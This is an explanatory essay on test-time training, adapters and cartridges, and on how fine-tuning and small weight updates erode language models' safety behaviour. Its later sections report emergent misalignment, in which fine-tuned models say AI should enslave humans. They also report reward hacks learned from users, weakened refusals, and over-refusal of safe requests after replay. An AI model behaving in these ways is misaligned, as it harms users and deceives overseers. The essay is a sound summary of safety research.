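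The weights don't change until the model has handled 1,000 fragments, so a safety test made up of short questions would finish before the first update and cover only W₀. The model also trains on its own writing once that fills a batch, which could reinforce a mistake or a bad habit within the session. Tandon and colleagues examined this only lightly, by having another model rate continuations of 8,000 fragments and reading about 20 of them. A tester can still reproduce any state by replaying the session, but the tests have to be as long as the sessions they are meant to cover.

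### Titans and memory by surprise

Titans, Google's design with a small memory module, belongs to the key-and-value family. *Titans* (2025) describes three parts: a core with a limited attention window, a long-term memory whose weights change during reading, and fixed parameters that hold knowledge about the task. The memory gives priority to surprising input, measuring surprise by the gradient, which is large when the memory's prediction is far from the actual value.

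Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a follow-up from the same group, give the update in two lines:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)

Mₜ = αₜMₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

M is the memory's weights, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the inner loss. S combines the latest surprise with a fading trace of earlier ones, so the text just after a surprising event also changes the memory. The factor α controls forgetting. If it stayed at 0.99 and nothing renewed an old entry, about 37% of that entry would remain after 100 fragments.

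The *ATLAS* paper reports better results than Titans on very long texts, up to ten million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent attempt to rebuild Titans, found the original results difficult to reproduce because the Titans paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

The group's terminology bears on whether a Titans memory makes a new model. In *ATLAS*, Behrouz and colleagues prefer "test time memorization" to "test time training" because the model's core parameters do not change and typically no skill carries over once the software clears the memory.

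### Hope and its different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) begins by comparing language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. A language model has knowledge from before its release and whatever is in its context, but it can't turn what is in its context into lasting knowledge. The paper describes a transformer as having parts that update at only two speeds. Attention responds to every token, while the layers that store knowledge never change after training.

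Nested Learning treats a model as a set of learning processes that run inside one another, each at its own speed. Hope, the system built on this idea, combines a version of Titans that learns how to modify itself with a "continuum memory system", a series of blocks that update at rates ranging from fast to slow. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, while slow blocks retain knowledge for longer. Information can also move between blocks, so the model may partly recover something that a fast block has lost.

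According to IBM Think, Google reported that Hope predicted text better and answered common-sense questions more accurately than a standard transformer and several recurrent networks. Hope and Titans also beat Mamba 2 and the earlier test-time training layers at finding details hidden in long texts. Gabe Goodhart of IBM thinks the work reduces interference with earlier learning but does not solve forgetting.

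### Resetting the weights or keeping them

A weight change that the software erases after one answer resembles working memory. The next task starts from W₀ again, so a tester needs only W₀ and the current task or document to reproduce the weights behind an answer. If the software keeps the change, the next answer depends on everything the copy has absorbed since release. To reproduce those weights, a tester would need the whole history in order, and may not have access to it. The changed copy then resembles a new version of the model that tests of W₀ did not cover.

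The same network design allows the updated weights to be either reset or kept. In the example with single numbers, W is 3 after two updates. An operator can set it back to 0 or save the 3 and load it the next morning, and the update arithmetic is the same either way. An alignment claim about a system with test-time training therefore has to include the reset policy, such as returning the weights to W₀ at the end of each document.

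Operators will sometimes have a reason not to reset. Tandon and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot kept training on video of its surroundings and improved much more when the researchers did not reset it. Akyürek and colleagues found that a single adapter trained on all the BIG-Bench Hard tasks did better than separate ones, because practice on one task helped with others. On ARC, a shared adapter solved seven fewer of the 80 puzzles than separate ones did. Resetting therefore sacrifices little performance when tasks have little in common, but more when an assistant does related work every day. Without resets, drift would also have the most time to accumulate in such an assistant.

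Hope has no single point at which working memory ends. Behrouz and colleagues class test-time training as a form of learning from context because what the model learned disappears with the context. That fits Hope's fast blocks, but its slow blocks are meant to hold knowledge for longer. If an operator keeps the slow blocks' changes between sessions, the resulting model counts as a new version, even if each change is very small.

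Suppose one block updates every 16 fragments and another every million, and a typical session has 100,000 fragments. The fast block changes 6,250 times in a session. The slow block changes once in about ten sessions, so a test confined to one session would probably miss the change. A developer could freeze the slow block and retest the model before each of that block's updates, much as developers do with ordinary releases. Resetting only the fast block would leave in place any changes already made to the slow block, so the next session would start from weights that nobody had tested.

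## The same memory as text and as weights

An operator who resets a model's weights after every session can still keep what the model learned by saving it as text. Suppose a design firm has 100,000 tokens of project notes, including one line about a client who wants prices in euros. The firm could put the notes in its AI assistant's context, train a small memory file on them, or convert them into an adapter. If the assistant quotes prices in euros in all three cases, it isn't obvious that only the adapter makes it a different model.

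### Notes in the context

As the model reads the notes, it stores attention's keys and values in the KV cache. The line about euros becomes a few entries in this cache, and the weights stay at W₀. The software can reuse the cache for later questions, but a long text needs a large cache. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) puts the cache at 84 GB for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 128,000 tokens of context. On a single processor, lengthening the context from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens cut an eight-billion-parameter model's maximum throughput by a factor of 77.

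### A cache made by training

Eyuboglu and colleagues replace the large cache with a much smaller one, which they call a cartridge. They start with a copy of the cached keys and values for the opening of the text, then adjust only those keys and values while keeping the model frozen.

The obvious way to train a cartridge is to have the model predict the notes token by token. Cartridges trained this way memorized a text almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model then did badly on questions that called for anything other than repeating it. The researchers got better results from a procedure they call self-study:

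1. The software shows the model a section of the notes, 512 to 4,096 tokens long, with a general instruction such as to ask a question about it or request a summary.
2. The model writes a question and answers it, with the section still in its context.
3. The software removes the section, loads the cartridge and has the model predict the same conversation.
4. Training adjusts the cartridge so that these predictions move closer to the ones the model made with the section in view.

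The last two steps are a form of context distillation, which trains a model to respond without a given text in its context as it would with the text there.

On tests with long documents, a model using cartridges answered as well as one given the full text, while using 38.6 times less memory on average. Cartridges also let a model with a 128,000-token limit draw on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few written sources. Training a cartridge took about 30 minutes on eight high-end processors, so the method makes sense only for notes that people consult often.

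A cartridge is hard to classify as either context or weights. It sits where context would go, and W₀ does not change. But its contents come from training, and Eyuboglu and colleagues define it as a kind of adapter. Its entries start as the values the model would compute from the first pages of the notes. Training gradually moves them away from those values, possibly to values that no text could produce, and no single training step turns context into weights.

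### An adapter made from the notes

Context distillation can also put the notes into an ordinary adapter, and researchers have used the technique since at least 2021. With c for the notes, x for a request and Δ for the adapter's effect on the weights, training tries to make this quantity small, averaged over many requests:

Σ p(y | x, c, W₀) log [p(y | x, c, W₀) / p(y | x, W₀ + Δ)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Paula and colleagues used to measure drift, but here it compares the adapted model without the notes to the base model with them. The hint-based training in OpenClaw-RL uses a similar comparison. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) does too, comparing a copy of the model that sees an expert's demonstration of a task with a copy that doesn't.

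Distilling each document separately is slow. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a hypernetwork to produce the adapter in one pass. The base model reads the notes once, and the hypernetwork converts the activity in each layer into a rank-8 adapter. It handles long texts in chunks of about 8,000 tokens and adds the results:

Δ = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₖAₖ

The firm's notes would make 13 chunks, for a total rank of 104. The conversion takes less than a second. In a test with a 128,000-token text, the adapted model needed less than 50 MB of extra memory to answer a question, compared with more than 12 GB when the text was in the context.

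Memory held in weights only partly matches the same memory held as text. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score that the base model got with the passage in its context. It did better at recalling a single fact. It almost always retrieved a four-digit number hidden in texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the length the base model could read.

*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to a model with 284 billion parameters. With an adapter made from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the base model. This test measures how well the adapter stores the text, but not whether the model can use it to answer a question.

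Charakorn and colleagues call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates" for moving into weights, because they otherwise take up space in every conversation. A model may learn a short instruction more easily than a passage full of facts. Still, a developer who moved a safety prompt into weights would need evidence that the model followed it as reliably as before, and a reading-comprehension score does not provide that.

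### A context as a rank-one weight change

A mathematical result suggests that text and weights are closer than they look. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the transformer block, the unit that language models stack in layers. In each block, attention gathers information from the context and passes it to a small network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for the current token without the context, and a′ the output with it. The block with the context computes Wa′. The researchers looked for a change ΔW that would give the same result without the context:

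(W + ΔW)a = Wa′

Many matrices satisfy this equation when a is not zero. The smallest is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, so this is the thinnest possible LoRA-style update.

For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Suppose the attention output is (1, 0) without the notes and (1, 1) with them. The difference a′ − a is (0, 1) and ‖a‖² is 1, so the formula gives

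```
ΔW = | 0  0 |        W + ΔW = | 1  0 |
     | 1  0 |                 | 1  1 |
```

The changed matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), which is what the original matrix produces when the notes are present. The rest of the block receives the same numbers in both cases, so it gives the same output.

Dherin and colleagues checked a fuller version of the formula on a ten-layer transformer they had trained on simple numerical problems. The two calculations differed by about one millionth. Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the basic result to all token positions and to later blocks in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, again testing it on simple problems. The formula describes the effect of the context as if the weights had changed, but in normal use the computer running the model doesn't calculate or store these changes.

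The formula contains a, which differs from token to token, so ΔW differs too. Suppose another token's attention output is (2, 0) with or without the notes. Any matrix that turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) must turn (2, 0) into (2, 2), which is wrong for this token, so no fixed matrix works for both. The notes are therefore equivalent to a separate weight change for each token, not to one lasting set of weights. Even with linear attention, where the context collects in a single fixed matrix, ΔW depends on the token.

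A single weight change can approximate the whole series of changes. Dherin and colleagues fitted one to as many as 100 sample tokens, and its error on new tokens shrank as the sample grew. But they used a one-layer model on one simple task. Doc-to-LoRA attempts something similar for real documents with one fixed adapter, so some loss compared with the text is unsurprising.

### What the equivalence proves

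These results support an argument against treating every adapted copy as a separate model. Developers expect an alignment claim about a model to hold across many conversations, so adding notes to the context does not normally make it a different model for that claim. A weight change can have the same effect as the notes. If an alignment claim is about how a system behaves, and the system behaves the same way with the memory in its weights as with the notes in its context, then the storage location alone cannot put the system outside the claim.

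The argument refutes the rule that any nonzero Δ makes a new model for alignment purposes, but it doesn't show that claims about the base model cover adapted copies in general. Dherin and colleagues start from a context and find a matching weight change. Their proof doesn't guarantee that every weight change has a matching context. An agent trained for months on its owner's approval may behave in ways that no set of notes would have produced in the base model, and the equivalence is no reason to extend claims about the base model to that agent.

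Even when an adapter is made from text, the adapted model has to match the base model given that text on the behaviour the claim is about. An adapted model could correctly quote prices in euros and still refuse fewer dangerous requests than the base model does with the same notes in its context. A tester can check this by giving both a wide range of requests, including harmful ones. If they respond alike, evidence about the base model with those notes also applies to the adapted model. This comparison isn't possible for an adapter trained on an owner's reactions unless somebody can write down what it learned.

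The premise about notes can also be challenged. A line in the notes saying that the user is a licensed security tester might make a model more willing to write attack code, without changing its weights. Someone who thinks an adapter with this effect needs its own safety test should think the notes need one too. The equivalence can therefore weaken an alignment claim about text memory instead of strengthening one about weight memory.

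### Reading, editing and deleting a memory

The three forms differ most when someone needs to correct or remove a memory. If the client switches to dollars, anyone at the firm can find the line in the text and change a word. An auditor can search the notes for an instruction to mislead customers and delete it without changing the rest. In a cartridge or an adapter, no single line holds the preference, and nobody can tell from reading the numbers that the client prefers euros.

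Doc-to-LoRA's adapter is a sum, so an operator could delete a chunk of notes by leaving out its term, but that would remove about 8,000 tokens to get rid of one line. It would be better to keep the text as the master copy. *vSFT* (2026) notes that people can store and edit such adapters as ordinary language, and that the software needs to turn them into weights only when they are used. The firm would correct the line, then generate a new adapter in under a second. This works only if the firm still has the text and nothing else has trained the adapter in the meantime.

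Reading the master copy still wouldn't reveal the side effects of training a memory into weights. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared LoRA adapters with cartridges, which are trained caches, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge unrelated to the training documents. As the adapters grew from 0.15 GB to 1.06 GB, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges of up to 0.96 GB, it fell only to 54.3%. The drop with LoRA fits Lin and colleagues' finding that a model lost most of its score on other factual questions after LoRA training on trivia. Neither experiment measured refusals or honesty, but both show that putting a memory into weights can change unrelated behaviour.

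The Internalizer includes such a change by design. Every adapter it generates contains a block that does not depend on the document, because Devine and colleagues found it wasteful to repeat a general correction for each chunk. Two firms with different notes would therefore receive the same correction. A tester could examine the block once for all firms, but would need to know it was there.

The cartridge did little harm to unrelated knowledge and left the weights unchanged, but it is as unreadable as an adapter. A rule that required extra scrutiny only when weights change would not cover it. Text is easier to inspect, but people who read the notes still can't see how the model will interpret them, and few will check 100,000 tokens line by line.

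### Whether text memory is enough

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that text can't do everything that weight changes can. If it could, developers could avoid many of these problems by keeping memory in notes. Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. His examples of real continual learning include AlphaZero, a program that reached expert level at board games by playing against itself, and a person who spends 20 years becoming an expert. Both learners develop new concepts, then build further concepts on them. He says no collection of notes would let a 15-year-old skip those 20 years.

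In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes imagines training a language model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and matrix multiplication, and the model has only a fixed number of layers to work through that chain each time it produces a token. Writing notes would not help, because the model would process them with the same unchanged weights and understand them no better than the textbooks. A human student's brain changes as she studies, so a page that made no sense to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth.

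Nobody has run this experiment, as Byrnes acknowledges, and a commenter called Alex disputes the prediction. He argues that for predicting the next token, updated weights and an updated KV cache differ little in principle, since both shape what the model does with its input. When a model writes down a conclusion, the result of its last layers becomes available to its first layers at the next step, so the number of layers doesn't limit the length of a chain of reasoning. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations it can easily use. Alex concedes that current models are bad at this and that the process might be very inefficient.

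Alex's other reply, which is more relevant to ordinary products, is that few jobs require anything like inventing linear algebra, even if text cannot support that. Models already know a great deal from training, and he thinks much AI research could proceed with existing concepts. Byrnes partly agrees about shorter tasks. He thinks a person who had read as much code as a language model could program for eight hours without learning anything new. The firm's assistant has an easier job still, because it already understands currencies and clients and only has to know which client wants which currency.

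This second reply seems stronger than the first, though it leaves many intermediate cases unresolved. An assistant that works at one firm for years might need a feel for the firm's customers or old software that nobody has been able to write down. Whether good notes can replace that experience is a practical question, and the answer may vary by job.

The dispute also affects how widely the equivalence argument applies. When another commenter suggested Doc-to-LoRA as a sign of progress, Byrnes replied that it was not what he meant by real continual learning. Context distillation mostly teaches a model to do without the text what it could already do with it, and Charakorn and colleagues treat the score with the text as an upper limit. The limit is not strict, since Devine and colleagues cite a system whose adapters outperformed the same instruction files in the context. But a tester can still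 compare such an adapter with the text. If Byrnes is right, no text could replace the most valuable weight changes, so a tester will have no equivalent notes to give the base model.

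## What small weight updates do to safety training

Testers can check directly whether an adapted copy is as safe as the base model, even if they cannot write down what the adapter has learned. A new LoRA adapter adds zero to the weights, so the copy is as safe as the base model before any training. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much of a model's safety behaviour remains after training on a user's data, with results ranging from nearly all of it to very little.

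### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that a model can stop refusing some harmful requests even when its new training data contains nothing harmful. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, a conversational model trained to refuse harmful requests. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public text collections of everyday instructions with suitable answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, a similar collection that includes pictures. They trained each model for one pass through the data.

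The researchers tested the models before and after this training with 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
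| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals weakened in every case, but even the most affected Llama model avoided the worst rating on more than 80% of the requests. Refusals consistently weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, so a short safety test that omitted these four would underestimate the damage.

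Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may forget its safety training (catastrophic forgetting), or helpfulness and harmlessness may compete, so that training a model to follow instructions makes it more willing to follow any instruction. Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. With 500 such examples mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. With 1,000, it was 22.1%, about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

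Both models are now obsolete, and their percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The finding is still relevant to Fazl Barez's hypothetical CodeBot, which refused less often because its users objected to refusals. The models in these experiments refused less often without any user objections.

### How much depends on the training settings

In a later study, *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), including Barez, challenge part of this picture, arguing that much of the loss comes from poor training settings. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with ordinary settings, it failed to refuse 15.96% of a standard set of harmful requests. They cut this to 4.62% by finding a better combination of learning rate (the size of each step), number of examples behind each step and number of passes through the data. The model's score on MT-Bench, a general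 test of following instructions, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. But its score on a set of complex, harmless requests fell from 80.48 to 74.76, so the safer settings made it less useful in some respects. On Alpaca, the safer settings reduced harmful answers from 18.46% to 8.08%, with a small drop in the MT-Bench score.

Smaller steps, each averaged over more examples, preserved refusals better. Kim and colleagues explain this with a "safety basin", a region of weight settings within which a model keeps its safety training. In their plots, performance on harmless prompts stayed stable as the weights moved far from their original values, but behaviour on harmful prompts changed within a much shorter distance. A large step can therefore take a model out of the safety basin without making it less useful, so the owner of an adapted copy would notice nothing wrong in everyday work.

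The researchers also tried keeping a running average of the weights during training:

M ← ηM + (1 − η)W

Here W is the latest weights, M is the average, which starts at the original weights, and η is a number between 0 and 1. With this method, harmful answers fell to 2.70% on Dolly and 3.08% on Alpaca, without extra safety data. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to knowledge that the average keeps from the original model, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula. With η at 0.25, the setting that gave 2.70%, the original weights make up a quarter of the average after one update but only about 0.1% after five. Averaging may smooth training, but it would not keep a copy near the tested model through thousands of updates, so it does not bound the updates.

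The most encouraging result for personal adapters is that with a LoRA adapter, 3.72% of answers were harmful, a lower share than with the best settings for training all the weights. Kim and colleagues also found that models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to give more harmful answers, and they think LoRA helps because it keeps the changes small.

The data mattered as much as the method. Fine-tuning on ORCA, another collection of harmless instructions, left the rate at 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. ORCA resembled a set of safety examples slightly more than Alpaca and Dolly did, but the researchers consider the resemblance too weak to explain the difference. A provider therefore can't assume that training on a user's innocent-looking history will leave refusals intact, or that it will damage them.

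These low figures apply to plainly worded requests and a simple measure that counts any answer with a stock refusal phrase as safe. On WildJailbreak, a set that includes disguised requests, the Llama model with the best settings still gave harmful answers to 48.85% of requests, compared with 57.50% after ordinary fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues give no WildJailbreak figure for the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of this failure the training caused.

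### Refusals as something a model forgets

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) took up the first of the two explanations from 2023. It treats safety training as the first task in a sequence and the user's data as the second, so losing refusals is an ordinary case of forgetting. Continual-learning researchers have studied forgetting for years, so there were several remedies to test. The study shares four authors with the one on training settings, and the two studies' explanations are compatible, since larger training steps overwrite more of what the model learned earlier.

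The researchers used 10,000 examples to teach LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests. Half paired harmful requests with refusals, and the rest paired requests that only sounded harmful with helpful answers, to discourage needless refusals. They then trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on one of three tasks: school mathematics, judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive, or writing Python code. Finally, they tested the model on three sets of harmful requests, and a second model judged the answers.

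| Method | Harmful answers: maths | Reviews | Code | Task score: maths | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8 | 95.4 | 20.7 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0 | 94.4 | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0 | 87.3 | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6 | 95.4 | 20.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4 | 94.5 | 18.9 |
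| MagMax | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8 | 90.4 | 14.6 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8 | 92.2 | 8.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics and code did far more damage here than in the study of training settings, even though it used LoRA. One likely reason is that the safety training, with 10,000 examples, was much lighter than what Meta gave its chat model. Another is that each fine-tuning step used only five examples, the kind of setting Kim and colleagues warn against.

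The three methods with the lowest rates all keep some safety examples, 5% as many as the user's own, or 250 for the mathematics task. They use these examples in more elaborate ways than simply replaying them.

A-GEM uses the stored examples to correct each update. Let g be the gradient on the user's data and s the gradient on the safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that g·s is negative, the method replaces g with

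g − (g·s / ‖s‖²) s

Suppose g is (1, −1) and s is (0, 1). Then g·s is −1 and the corrected gradient is (1, 0). The correction removes the part that would have made the model worse on the safety examples and keeps the rest of the user's lesson.

Dark Experience Replay, or DER, stores more about each example. Alongside a harmful request, it keeps the logits of the safety-trained model, which are the raw scores that the model gave every possible next word fragment. During the later training it minimizes

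error on the user's data + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where x is a stored request, z the old logits, f(x) the logits the model produces now, and λ the weight on remembering. Suppose the safety-trained model would begin its reply to a dangerous request with "I" 70% of the time, "Sorry" 25% of the time and "Sure" almost never. If the stored refusal begins with "I", simple replay teaches only that "I" was right. The logits also record that "Sorry" was a good alternative and that "Sure" was a very poor one, so each example preserves more of the old behaviour.

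Elastic Weight Consolidation estimates how important each weight was to the safety training and penalizes changes to the important ones, without storing any examples. The method protected refusals poorly on mathematics and reduced the score on code by more than half. Learning without Forgetting compares the model's internal activity on the user's data with that of the safety-trained model. MagMax merges the weights from the two stages after training.

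In the table's results for harmless data, Refresh Learning had lower rates of harmful answers than DER, and A-GEM had similar rates with better task scores. Alssum and colleagues prefer DER because it was the most robust when part of the user's data was harmful. When a tenth of the examples were harmful, the rate of harmful answers across the three tasks was 1.7% to 5.9% with DER, 5.8% to 7.2% with simple mixing, and 6.8% to 16.6% with A-GEM. A-GEM removes conflicts from the gradient, which works less well when the user's data directly contradicts the safety examples. With a larger share of harmful examples, DER's rate still stayed below 5% on mathematics, while Learning without Forgetting failed.

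DER also made the model more cautious. In the runs with some harmful data, it refused 8.9% to 16.1% of safe requests that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. A copy that refuses too much can fail to meet an alignment claim that the model helps with legitimate questions about medicines or computer security.

Replaying safety examples avoids the privacy problem that replay creates for personal agents, because the developer writes the examples and can send the same ones to every copy. The agent needs only a few hundred. With DER, 3.5% of answers were harmful with 50 stored examples, and 2.3% with 250.

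The benefit varied with the base model. Alssum and colleagues compared other model families only on mathematics, where DER reduced harmful answers from 83.7% to 7.1% in Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% in Gemma-2B. A developer who relied on the Llama result would underestimate Mistral's rate. The experiments also stopped after one user task, so they don't show whether the same 250 examples would still protect refusals after fifty tasks.

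Weight changes that last for only one answer can also affect refusals. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found that the mildest adaptation they tried weakened refusals in several smaller models but left those of larger models near their original level. Stronger adaptation weakened refusals in the larger models too.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

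A copy can keep its refusals and still become less aligned. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe the clearest case, extending work they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

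The researchers measured this with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored the harm in each answer. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original never did. Some answers claimed AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

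In control experiments, models trained on secure code showed no such change. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore hypothesize that the effect comes from the apparent intent behind the answers, not just their content. In the original data, an assistant gives a trusting user harmful code without saying so, and the model may learn to be that kind of assistant.

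Models with emergent misalignment mostly still refused openly harmful requests. Testing an adapted copy only with such requests, as the studies of forgetting did, might therefore miss the misalignment. Conversely, a model can lose its refusals without misbehaving more broadly, and Betley and colleagues found that the two conditions are distinct. Whether an adapted copy inherits the original's safety training therefore has to be tested separately for each behaviour.

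Asking for answers formatted as program code also raised the rate of misaligned answers, including in some models that had seemed unaffected by the ordinary questions. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil. The resulting misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same layout as the training data. A copy that learned something harmful from its owner's spreadsheets might therefore show it mainly when working on spreadsheets.

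Most owners would not ask an assistant for anything like insecure code, but later studies that Betley and colleagues cite produced the same effect by fine-tuning on poor medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of reward hacking. Reward hacking is a concern for systems that learn while in use, because Composer learned two reward hacks from ordinary users' sessions, making broken tool calls and asking needless questions. Cursor did not report any wider misconduct, and these two hacks do not harm users in the way a hidden security flaw does.

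### How a thin adapter can reach many answers

Training very few new parameters can cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues report that Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with a single rank-one LoRA adapter. A rank-one adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix contains 8,192 numbers, or about one for every 850,000 parameters in a seven-billion-parameter model.

The arithmetic of a rank-one adapter helps explain how such a change could have broad effects. Its matrices A and B shrink to a single row a and a single column b, and the output for an input x is

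W′x = Wx + b(a·x)

The product a·x is a single number, so the adapter can only add a multiple of the list b, whatever the input. For example, if a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 2), the adapter adds (0, 6) for the input (3, 5) and (0, 2) for the input (1, 4). It can't add anything to the first position because the first entry of b is zero.

This severely restricts the form of the change, but not how many answers it affects. A network represents some traits as directions in its internal numbers, and researchers call these directions features. If b points along a feature for a general manner of behaving, the adapter moves the model toward that manner whenever a·x is large, whether the conversation is about marriage or programming. Betley and colleagues cite evidence for such a mechanism. Training on insecure code strengthened a feature that researchers named a "toxic persona", which then became active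 on unrelated requests. They consider shared features a well-supported hypothesis but still list the cause as an open question.

The direction of a change therefore matters as well as its size. Across models, harmful answers tend to increase with distance from the original weights, but a short move in the wrong direction could do more harm than a long move in another. The same was true of capability in GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model. A rule that exempted small adapters from safety testing would exempt some that change a model's behavior across many subjects.

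### Disagreement about causes

Researchers in 2026 disagreed about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect was generally more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67). Betley and colleagues, however, cite work that found it in chat models with as few as half a billion parameters. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies used different data and an effect can appear in a model without appearing consistently. Most personal adapters today run on models far below 200 billion parameters, which is somewhat reassuring.

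Researchers also disagree about whether developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every ten training steps. Models trained on secure code and those trained on insecure code began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps, and their coding ability kept improving after that. The researchers doubted that stopping early would give a model the coding skill without the misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually master the task before they become misaligned, and that stopping at the right point avoids misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. A lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance, which fits the earlier results on refusals.

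Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success with training schedules. They found no strong case in which a different schedule gave better broad alignment while fitting the training data equally well. The difference may come from the requirement of equal fit, because a model that stops training early fits the data less well. Early stopping would in any case be hard to apply to an agent that never finishes learning, because its developer would have to judge when to stop each time the agent learned from new material.

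Zhang and colleagues also recorded the activity inside a model as it read the test questions, before any narrow training. From these records they could predict, to some extent, how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after the training. Some weak points of the adapted copy are therefore already present in the base model, where a tester could look for them before anyone adapts it.

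*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models initially trained on different material about AI, including one given extra text about aligned AI. Some began with much lower rates of misalignment than others, but all four showed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets. This is strong evidence against assuming that a copy will stay aligned because its base model scored well. However, the fine-tuning data was deliberately bad, and milder data might affect the initially safer models less than the others.

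*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives the most sceptical account. It reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples appeared to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this recovery depended on the length of the responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The study found only limited evidence of a stable internal change and attributed some of the behaviour to quirks of the data and the tests.

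These doubts weaken the idea that narrow training gives a model lasting bad values, but they are less reassuring to someone who relies on an adapted copy. If a model's behavior can change back and forth with details such as response length, a copy that behaved well in one test may behave differently after the next few updates, and its owner could not tell from their own requests that it had changed.

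### Remedies that can hide the problem

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a way to prevent emergent misalignment by stopping fine-tuning from strengthening the features behind it. The method first identifies a small set of these features by checking that they cause the misconduct, then penalizes changes in them during fine-tuning. Across six subject areas, this cut emergent misalignment by 93%, but incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. A provider could build such a penalty into the update rule for every user's adapter. The provider would first have to find the right features in its own base model, and the method protects only against misconduct that those features control.

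Other remedies change the training data. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and a little harmless training afterwards reduced it. On that evidence, a typical owner's history, with perhaps a few bad examples among thousands, would pose little risk.

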